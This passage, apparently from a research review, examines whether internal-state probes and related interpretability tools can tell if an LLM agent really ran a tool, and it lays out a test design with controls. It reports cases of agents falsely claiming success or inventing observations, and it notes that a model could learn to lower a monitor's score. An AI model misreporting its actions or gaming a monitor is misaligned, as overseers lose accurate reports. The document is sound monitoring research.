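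The patching results are also inconclusive. At layers 48 and 64, copying the state moved the output towards the malicious version, and the reverse swap moved it back by almost the same amount. Syed and Yasaei take this to mean that the model uses a non-linearly encoded signal that linear probes miss. But within a channel, linear probes were at least 91% accurate at these layers. Each channel might have its own linear direction, or the same direction with a different offset.

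Copying the whole state at the last token also copies information about what the model is about to write. In GPT-OSS 120B, the effect of patching rose steadily with depth until it was complete at the last layer, as it must be, because the next token depends only on that layer's state. In Llama, the malicious and harmless prompts led to different first tokens in only six of the 50 cases. The forward swap changed the token in five of those six and the reverse swap in all six. These results show that the late states determine the output. Testing for a signal that doesn't depend on the channel would require copying a state from a malicious chat prompt into a harmless tool prompt, or changing only the state's component along a probe's direction.

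A probe for *A* should carry over from `pytest` to `send_email` but not from tool results to pasted text, because test output that the user pastes in doesn't mean that the agent ran the tests. Syed and Yasaei probed only tool descriptions, which the model reads before it acts, and not tool results. Their study still shows that hidden states can differ with the channel through which text arrives, as any signal for "I did this" would require.

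### Probes that read the task

Fomin and colleagues state a general objection to such probes in their title, *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. They base it partly on comparing a probe with a simple guess and testing it on a new domain.

Both checks apply to the tool-call errors, where the programming language corresponds to the domain. A guess based on the language alone would score close to the reported transfer. Yeats and colleagues held out kinds of error but not languages, so their result doesn't refute the objection.

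A stricter control compares several attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this is needed with two bugs in Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each bug ten times, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A detector that ignores the session and gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50 because all ten attempts get the same score.

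Over a large benchmark, almost all comparisons are between different tasks. Let λ be the share of pairs of a failed and a successful session that come from the same task and the same model. The overall AUROC is then

AUROC_all = λ · AUROC_same + (1 − λ) · AUROC_different.

In the datasets the researchers examined, λ was below 0.0007. A probe's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task therefore barely affects its overall score. On one dataset of 80,036 sessions, a detector that used only a model's failure rate on each task had an overall score of 0.945.

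The researchers then tested hidden-state probes on two open-weight models that had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. The probes used hidden states from four layers, at the last token the agent had written after one, three, five and ten turns, to predict whether the session would fail. Within the same task, the average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. The same hidden states did contain other information that probes could detect: they identified the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and encoded the session's length almost perfectly. For Laguna, the data ruled out a same-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

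*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model that reasons before answering. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.849. On 22 problems with 256 attempts each, it did no better than chance at telling successful from failed attempts at the same problem. A new probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, started at chance and reached an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. Three of the 22 problems accounted for most of the early signal. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

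*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe for malicious instructions planted in what a computer-using agent sees. The probe distinguished attacked sessions from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but its AUROC was only 0.489, about chance, when it had to distinguish attacks from a scrambled control. The probe had apparently detected that something was out of place, whether or not it was an attack.

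These results don't show that models lack a record of their actions, because they concern predicting a future failure rather than detecting a past action. After three turns, a successful attempt and a failed one may not yet differ in any way that matters, but the transcript usually contains evidence of whether the tests have already run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found stronger signals later in the sessions. On a fixed set of sessions, the within-task score of a predictor based on visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

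The objection does apply to how researchers have measured success. *MCAIR* pooled solvable and impossible tasks, and Yeats and colleagues pooled easy Python requests with hard Java ones, so part of each score could come from comparisons between tasks. A high score on a new tool would have the same weakness if the sessions in which the tool ran differed in difficulty from those in which it didn't.

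### One effect through two tools

The closest test of transfer between tools concerns an agent that is about to change a file. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, Sarfati studied a model working on real software problems. The report is undated, but a build stamp in one of its transcripts is from 8 September 2026.

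After every call, Sarfati's harness compared all the files with a snapshot from the start of the session. It labelled a call an overwrite if a file from the snapshot had changed or disappeared. Much like an execution log, the label therefore records what happened on the computer, not what the model wrote. The linear probe read the hidden state at the token that opens a tool call, before the model had written the tool's name or the command.

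In the first set of sessions, the agent had a dedicated editing tool and a command line. The probe had an AUROC of 0.981, but most of this came from the agent's choice of tool. Of 579 overwrites, 561 used the editing tool, while nearly all the harmless calls used the command line. A score based only on which tool the agent was about to use reached 0.959.

Sarfati therefore removed the editing tool and collected 300 new sessions in which every change had to go through the command line. He paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, at a similar step and with a similar prompt length. For example, he paired a Python script that changed a file with one that didn't. He trained a second probe on sessions from eight repositories and tested it on four others.

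| What scores the commands | AUROC on 350 matched commands |
|---|---|
| New probe | 0.986 |
| First probe, applied unchanged | 0.940 |
| The text of the command, once written | 0.966 |
| Probe for "Python or another kind of command" | 0.655 |
| Step, prompt length and whether the model wrote reasoning | 0.576 |

The second row shows the transfer test. The first probe was trained on overwrites made almost entirely with the editing tool, yet it detected command-line overwrites nearly as well as a probe trained on them. It scored 0.939 on the three repositories that neither probe was trained on. This is good evidence that the model represents "about to change a file" in much the same way for both tools. The test is imperfect because the first set of sessions also contained 18 command-line overwrites. The report also gives no result for transfer in the other direction.

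The objection about reading the situation is weaker here. The new probe scored between 0.97 and 1.0 within each of the four test repositories, so it wasn't just recognising which repository was easier to edit. Sarfati did not compare repeated attempts at the same point in a task, but the matching removed the most obvious differences. Another common objection, that a probe detects only the next word, fails for the command-line sessions because the same fixed text followed the opening token on every call, and the commands differed only after that.

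The new probe also did not rely on the model having written down a plan. It scored 0.978 on the 194 of 350 commands for which the model had written no reasoning. On the other 156, it scored 0.994, while another language model that read the reasoning scored 0.893.

The result supports a signal shared between tools, but only for tools that do the same thing. The editing tool and the command line can both change a file, whereas `pytest` and `send_email` have different effects. A model could have separate signals for changing files, running tests and sending messages, each independent of the tool it uses. This would be a version of the tool-specific account, with a signal for each effect instead of each tool. To support the shared account, the probe would have to detect a completed test run or a sent email. It shouldn't be expected to detect either, because it was trained to distinguish changing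 files from everything else.

The probe's errors show that it tracks what the model intends to do. Most of its five false alarms were edits that the model attempted but that failed, for instance because the text to be replaced wasn't in the file. Most of its 11 misses were indirect changes, such as when the model ran a file-rewriting script it had written several turns earlier. The probe also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files the model had created, which are labeled harmless.

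In one session, the agent wrote a script to change existing files but ran it from the wrong directory, so it crashed and changed nothing. After reading the error, the agent noted the mistake in its reasoning and ran the script again successfully. The intention was the same both times, so a probe that tracks intention should score both calls high. A signal that the change had been made would have to stay low at the first tool result and rise at the second. Sarfati's probe did not cover tool results.

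## How to test the three accounts in a deployed model

Sarfati's probe works just before a command, so it can't show whether a model represents afterwards that the command ran. To test that, a developer would have to take readings after the tool result, for several tools with different effects, and for both true and false reports about each. No published study appears to have run that full comparison. Xu and colleagues come closest, but all their unfaithful reports are from tasks designed to fail, so their probe may have detected the task rather than the missing action. Other studies have tested most of the parts separately, and a developer could combine them as follows.

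### Sessions that split at the tool call

Suppose the developer gives the agent 300 jobs for each of four tools: `pytest`, `send_email`, `create_event` (which adds a calendar entry) and `web_search`. Each job has several numbered steps, and step 3 needs the tool. The tools need to have different effects because a probe that works for two ways of editing a file may detect only file edits.

The agent works normally until it writes the call for step 3. The harness then saves the session and continues it in two branches. In one, it runs the call and returns the result, so *A* = 1. In the other, nothing runs, so *A* = 0, and the context contains a clue to this. For half of the jobs, the clue is a notice that the harness refused the call. For the other half, the harness removes the call, and the user pastes in the output from the first branch and says they ran the tool themselves. A probe that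 only detects a tool result would misclassify the refusals, since they arrive in the same format, and one that only detects "42 passed" would misclassify the pasted output.

Running each job twice would be a poor substitute for splitting a saved session. When Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice with identical settings and random sampling turned off, the two runs still received different labels on about 15% of tasks.

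The user then asks about step 3, and the harness writes one of two fixed answers into the agent's turn. Each answer has the same wording for every tool, much as Gong and colleagues kept their paired prompts identical apart from one verb. The developer records every layer's hidden state at the full stop.

| | "I ran the tool for step 3." (*C* = 1) | "I did not run the tool for step 3." (*C* = 0) |
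|---|---|---|
| The tool ran (*A* = 1) | True | False denial |
| The tool did not run (*A* = 0) | Fabricated action | True |

With equal numbers in the four cells, knowing whether the sentence is true doesn't help to predict *A*. Surprise doesn't help either, because both false sentences will probably be unexpected to the model, and the tool ran in only one of those cells. A linear probe trained on all four cells therefore can't use truth or surprise to predict *A*. Four tools, 300 jobs, two branches and two sentences give 4,800 readings.

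The labels come from the execution log, which should record both the arguments the model wrote and those the harness executed, as Gurram's logs do, along with the exit status. A tool that started and then crashed counts as *A* = 1. If a tool changes something, the developer can also check the effect, as Sarfati did with files. For email, the developer could check a mail server's records.

For each tool, the developer trains the probe on 200 jobs and tests it on the other 100, keeping all branches of a job in the same set. The developer should choose the layer using only the training jobs, since picking the best of 80 layers on the test jobs would inflate the score. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which looks for hidden counters in language model agents, follows both rules.

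### Four controls

The probe sees none of the following sessions in training.

| Control | What the execution log holds | What the context holds | Score expected from a signal for *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent drop | Half of the calls ran | The same call and "Request received", whether or not it ran | No difference, so an AUROC of 0.5 |
| Another agent's log | No call by this agent | The usual call and result, in a user message that credits another agent | Low |
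| Summary | The call ran | One line of summary in place of the call and its result | High or low, depending on the line |
| Failed run | The call ran and crashed | The call and the crash message | High |

In the silent-drop sessions, every call that runs has a matching call that doesn't, with the same text, hidden states and score. The AUROC must therefore be 0.5, apart from rounding. A higher figure points to a fault in the experiment. For example, a call that runs may take longer, and a later timestamp in the context could reveal that it ran.

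For the same reason, the agent's own report is limited evidence of what it did. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes 160 runs in which the agent received no error signal. In some of them, the agent undid its own work and then reported success. When the session was broken visibly, by clearing the cookies and reloading the page, the model Mistral Small noticed the login page and reported honestly in 18 of 20 runs. The login page gave the model a clue that the silent drop does not provide.

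A high score on another agent's log would mean that the probe detects that the tests ran, regardless of who ran them. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) used a similar arrangement to study how a model reports on logged work. It gave GPT-5.6-sol a log of actions in a single message. A separate model call had generated the log, and GPT-5.6-sol had executed none of the actions. Findings from such a set-up concern how a model reads a log, and this control could help settle whether they extend to the model's own actions.

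The summary control needs summaries that mention the run, deny it or leave it out, each with and without a real run behind it. If two sessions have the same summary, the probe can't distinguish them, so its score should follow the summary and not the log. High accuracy before the summary doesn't show that the probe will be accurate after it. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to say whether a word had come from them or from the user. They identified their own words with 100% accuracy, but the paper attributes this to the words still being in the context.

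The failed runs are most useful when compared with the refusals from the main design. Both end in an error message, but the tool ran only in the failed runs. If the probe gives them similar scores, it has probably learned to detect success, and as a monitor it would treat a crashed test run as a fabricated one.

### What the probe has to beat

The developer should also train a word-count classifier on the same transcripts, with the same division of jobs. This baseline can be strong. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found 616 sessions, out of 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions, in which the agent had failed but claimed success, for instance by announcing a refund that the database didn't contain. Text classifiers separated these sessions from real successes with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on new tasks. Five language models acting as judges never exceeded 0.65,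 even with the full task specification.

A probe that reaches 0.85 on the tools in its training data may therefore be detecting only what word counts would also detect. Testing whether it transfers to new tasks is more informative, because the text classifiers' scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse. The textual clues ran through whole sessions, since removing the agent's closing message in a separate test lowered the AUROC only from 0.932 to 0.924. Splitting each session at the call removes most of these clues, because the two branches share everything before it. The main clues left are the refusal notice and the user's remark about the pasted output, so the developer should write many versions of both and reserve some for the test.

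No probe can extract more about *A* than the text contains, so a good enough reader of the text could match any probe. The word-count baseline only shows whether crude cues are enough. Another baseline that takes little compute is the probability the model assigns to the fixed sentence. Bhandari and Lingthep compared their probe with a similar measure, the model's uncertainty over its own call.

The developer should also retrain the probe on shuffled labels, swapping "ran" and "did not run" at random within each job. Any score above 0.5 then comes from chance or from a flaw in the procedure. Sarfati retrained the probe ten times on shuffled labels, and the average AUROC was 0.49. Ten more retrainings on shuffled activations averaged 0.46, but two reached 0.63 and 0.64. One or two shuffles could therefore give a misleadingly high or low score. With several hundred, the developer can count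 how many score at least as high as the real probe.

### An invented transfer table

The next step is to train a probe on each tool and test it on all four, using only test sessions in which the model claims to have performed the action. The numbers below are invented to illustrate roughly what each account predicts if the design has balanced the surface cues and any real signal is fairly strong.

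| Account | Probe trained on | `pytest` | `send_email` | `create_event` | `web_search` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distinction | `pytest` | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| | `send_email` | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| | `create_event` | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| | `web_search` | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Tool-specific | `pytest` | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| | `send_email` | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
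| | `create_event` | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| | `web_search` | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Shared | `pytest` | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| | `send_email` | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | `create_event` | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| | `web_search` | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The diagonal cells, where each probe is tested on the tool it was trained on, show whether the hidden states contain *A* in a linear form at all. The other 12 cells show how well each probe transfers to the other tools. Real results would probably be messier than these three patterns. If the probes for `send_email` and `create_event` worked on each other's tools but not on `pytest` or `web_search`, the model might have one signal for changing something in the world and another for getting information back. If every transfer cell came out near 0.64, the hidden states could contain a weak common part alongside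 strong tool-specific parts, as in the earlier invented example with **s** and **u**ₖ. A single poor column suggests that the sessions for that tool contain weak clues to *A*, and a single poor row suggests a badly trained probe.

How far the developer can trust a cell depends on the number of sessions behind it. For a true AUROC of *a* and *n* test cases in each class, a common approximation to the standard error is

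SE² = [*a*(1 − *a*) + (*n* − 1)(*q*₁ − *a*²) + (*n* − 1)(*q*₂ − *a*²)] / *n*²,

where *q*₁ = *a* / (2 − *a*) and *q*₂ = 2*a*² / (1 + *a*). With *a* = 0.60 and *n* = 100, the standard error is about 0.04, so a measured 0.60 is compatible with anything from 0.52 to 0.68. Halving the error takes about 400 cases per class. At an AUROC of 0.92 the error is only 0.02, which makes strong signals much easier to establish than weak ones.

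A table with 16 cells is also likely to contain some high values by chance. If every true value is 0.5, the highest cell will typically be around 0.57. The average of the 12 transfer cells is therefore a better guide than the highest cell. Its standard error is between about 0.01 and 0.02, depending on how correlated the cells' errors are. An average of 0.55 would be decent evidence of some transfer, but a single cell at 0.55 would not.

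Even a clean table can't rule out the no-distinction account, since the model's reports may not depend on what the probe reads.

### Changing the signal on three tools and asking about the fourth

The developer can test whether the model's reports use the signal by extracting it from sessions with `pytest`, `send_email` and `create_event`, changing it in sessions with `web_search`, and checking whether the model's answers about the search change.

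*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) provides a template for changing hidden states after a tool has returned something. It compares each problem's hidden states after a corrupted tool result with those after a correct one, and averages the difference over 200 problems. This gives a direction **v** of length 1, which the experiment tests on another 100 problems. From the first tool result onward, it changes the hidden states to

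**h** + α*g***v**,

where *g* is the average distance between the two conditions along **v**. With α = 1, the edit is as large as the natural difference, which guards against brute force. In the tests on GPT-OSS, only 77 of the 100 runs received a tool result, so the other 23 got no steering at all. A developer should report such runs separately, because they dilute the effect.

For the question of having acted, **v** would be the average difference between the "ran" and "did not run" cases over the three training tools, at the tokens just after the tool result. It is best applied in `web_search` sessions whose result is only "Request received", because the text in those sessions doesn't show whether the tool ran. The model then answers "Did you run the tool for step 3?", and the developer compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

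A vector that made the model more agreeable would also pass this test. The developer should therefore also ask "Was step 3 skipped?", because a vector that represents the step as done should make "Yes" less likely. The developer should also ask about step 5, which the agent hasn't reached. Observing what the agent does would be an even better test. If the user tells it to finish whatever is missing, a model that represents the search as done should move on, and one that represents it as not done should search again.

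The comparison vectors are `web_search`'s own "ran" vector, random vectors and vectors for unrelated topics, all of the same length. If the borrowed vector changes the answers about as much as the tool's own vector does, the result favours the shared account. If only the tool's own vector works, the tool-specific account is more likely. If neither works better than the vectors for unrelated topics, the model's reports may not use any internal distinction between running a tool and not running it, or the edit may have missed a copy of the information elsewhere. A small test can detect only a fairly large effect. With 100 sessions per condition, a rise in "Yes" answers from 50% to 70% is about three standard errors.

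In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) did this kind of transfer for the decision to call a tool. They derived one direction from questions suited to a search tool, a calculator or Python, then subtracted it from the model's activations on prompts that offered one of six other tools. The table shows how much this lowered the log-probability of the token that opens a call, compared with subtracting a direction of equal length derived from each tool's own requests.

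| Tool absent from the three | Direction from the three tools | The tool's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 25.3 | 18.4 |
| Weather | 20.1 | 18.8 |
| Unit conversion | 26.8 | 23.1 |
| Email | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| SQL (database queries) | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| Stock prices | 23.9 | 16.6 |

The borrowed direction was stronger for five of the six tools, perhaps because it came from a few thousand questions, while each tool's own direction came from only 200 matching requests. It also had little effect on which tool the model chose. When Chen and colleagues added it to Qwen3-4B in a session with three tools, the model called a tool on 82% of questions, up from 7%, and for each type of question at least 90% of the calls were to the suitable tool. Gong and colleagues had not measured this. However, Chen and colleagues mixed the three tools when they derived the direction, so any bias towards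 one tool may have averaged out.

As with Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector, every call opens with the same token, and nothing has run when the direction takes effect. The study demonstrates the method, including how to match vector lengths, but provides little evidence about whether a record of finished actions would transfer as well.

### From staged sessions to a deployed model

People outside an AI company can't read a closed model's hidden states, but they control the tool results in their own harness. They could build the branches, apply the four controls and ask the model whether the tool ran. Its answers would show whether its reports follow the evidence in the context, but not whether an internal signal contradicts a false report. To test that, outsiders would need an open-weight model, or a developer who runs their sessions and returns the probe's scores.

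Real fabrications also differ from staged ones. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent handling a booking in a web browser. It clicked on a page element, didn't take the snapshot that would have shown it the result, and said it could see the reservation details. Based on that invented observation, it created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and times. The agent skipped the step itself, whereas in the staged sessions the harness or the user causes the gap, and the model also reads a notice or a remark about it.

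The developer therefore has to test the finished probe on claims that the agent made unprompted, and match each fabricated claim in the logs with a true claim about the same tool, from a similar point in a similar job. If 1% of sessions contain a fabricated action, collecting 100 cases takes about 10,000 sessions, and collecting 100 for each of four equally affected tools takes about 40,000. Adding more honest sessions to the test improves its precision only a little. With 100 fabricated cases and 9,900 honest ones, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.60 is still 0.03.

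The true rate could be well above or below 1%. In Advani's data, 6% of sessions (616) contain a false claim of success, but only 15 of these are among the 4,050 telecom sessions. At the telecom rate, collecting 100 false claims would take 27,000 sessions. Some failures may not occur at all. In a third of the command-line sessions, Sarfati told the agent not to change any existing file, and it never changed one in 2,110 calls. The probe was therefore scored on changes the agent was allowed to make, and a forbidden change might look different inside the model.

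Since AUROC doesn't depend on how rare fabrications are, the developer should also report the area under the precision-recall curve, as Yeats and colleagues do. This area reflects what share of the flagged cases are real. If 1% of cases are positive, a useless detector scores about 0.01 on it, compared with 0.5 on AUROC. Sarfati chose a threshold on the training repositories, and on new repositories it caught 93.8% of the overwrites and flagged 2.9% of the matched harmless commands. If 100 of 10,000 sessions contained a fabricated action, a probe that did equally well would catch about 94 of them and raise about 290 false alarms.

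If the developer has the execution log, checking the model's report against it is easier and more exact than using any probe. Sarfati similarly recommends pairing the overwrite probe with a direct check on the files. A probe would be more useful when the developer can't get the log, for example because an outside service runs the tool, but only if the text the tool returns contains some clue about whether the action happened.

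Training may move or remove the signal. *When Does Reward Teach State?* includes a preliminary experiment in which reinforcement learning neither created nor removed a readable counter in a language model. After training, a probe for the counter beat chance by 0.30 to 0.43, about as much as before. But that training rewarded the model for its moves in a small artificial task. Training that rewards convincing reports, as OpenAI believes happened with o3, could have a quite different effect on a signal for having acted. After each round of training, the developer should test the old probe unchanged and also train a new one. If only the new probe works, the signal has moved, and if neither works, the model may have lost it. The developer should also keep the probe's score out of the training reward, because a model could learn to lower the score without reporting more honestly.

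### Reading the signal with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens and tests it on Anthropic's Claude models. The lens estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, at that point or later. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled sessions, and it produces words rather than a direction with no obvious meaning.

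The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the last layer's state would change if one number in an earlier state changed slightly. For each layer ℓ, the method averages this table over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of an earlier token *t* and a token *t*′ at or after it:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_last,*t*′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,*t*.

It then treats *J*_ℓ**h** as if it were the last layer's state and applies *W*, the matrix with which the model normally turns that state into a score for every token:

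readout = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*_ℓ**h**)).

The highest-scoring tokens describe the state. Averaging over many prompts filters out effects the state has only in one context, leaving the tokens it generally makes the model more likely to produce.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. This is only one example, and the model was counting in text, not using a tool. Still, if the shared account is right, a developer might find similar words in the readout after a tool result. Each token has its own vector in the hidden states, so the developer could score all 16 cells along the vector for "done" or "ran" without training anything. A high AUROC for all four tools would support a shared signal, and because the vector was not fitted to these sessions, it can't reflect quirks learned from them.

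The lens could also provide a cleaner intervention. It assigns a vector to each token, so a developer could measure how much of the vectors for "ran" and "skipped" the hidden state contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. In the study, Claude silently chose soccer when asked to think of a sport, but reported rugby after the "Soccer" and "Rugby" amounts were swapped. In a session about tests, the developer should judge the result by whether the agent runs the tests again. The method selects vectors for their effect on words, so a change in the agent's words alone would be weak evidence.

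Another result from the study helps explain how a model could contain a readable signal that doesn't affect its reports. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part that a few lens vectors can express and a remainder. The expressible part made up only 6% to 7% of the typical vector's variance. But swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. A developer could split a probe's direction in the same way. If only the expressible part changes the model's answers about its tool use, the remainder may be information that the probe can read but the model doesn't use in its reports.

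An empty readout from the lens doesn't prove that the model has no signal. In its basic form, the lens covers only single tokens, so it has a vector for "ran" but none for "I ran it and not the user". Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. What it shows also depends on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, no word for "adjective" appeared in the readout. Such words appeared only when the question asked for the part of speech. The developer should therefore take readings both before and after the user asks about step 3.

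Inserted sentences may themselves cause reactions in the model. After its final training, the model's readout contained "BUT" when someone had written words into its response that went against its preferences. In the staged sessions, the fixed sentence could cause a similar reaction that appears alongside any signal for *A*. The site Neuronpedia offers lens readouts for open-weight models, so outsiders can at least try the reading part of the test.

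### Checking the reading against edits

Finding "skipped" in the readout before a false report may not be enough to conclude that the model knew the tests hadn't run. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that claims about what a model knew often imply that it would have behaved differently if it had believed something else. Their method, CHIVE, tests these implied predictions by editing the prompt.

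CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each prompt, and another model flags unexpected behaviour in them. An agent then investigates each case with 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. In one case, a model made a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names, so renaming them should prevent the error.

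Karvonen and colleagues used the measured outcomes to evaluate three tools that describe hidden states, including an activation oracle. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its estimates were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. This result held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

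The evaluation did not include the Jacobian lens or probes trained on one specific question, and Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours tested were simple. They also warn that a representation of past deception could differ greatly from an intention to deceive, which matters for any reading taken after the agent has acted. A readout alone is only suggestive evidence of why an agent made a false report.

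The developer could apply the same method to the transcript of a naturally occurring case in which an agent reported a test run that never took place. One edit would add the missing call and its result, another would add a notice that no test has run, and a third would delete the agent's earlier sentence "Tests are done, moving on". If deleting that sentence stops the false report and adding the notice doesn't, the agent was relying more on its own words than on the record of its calls. With 30 responses per version, the difference between two false-report rates has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so only changes of about 25 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

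The developer can then repeat the comparison from CHIVE with the new signal. One predictor sees only the transcript, and another also sees the probe's score or the lens readout. For each edit, both estimate whether the agent will still claim to have run the tests. If the signal doesn't improve the predictions, the developer has no evidence that it explains the agent's claim, even if it separates the cells of the staged experiment well.
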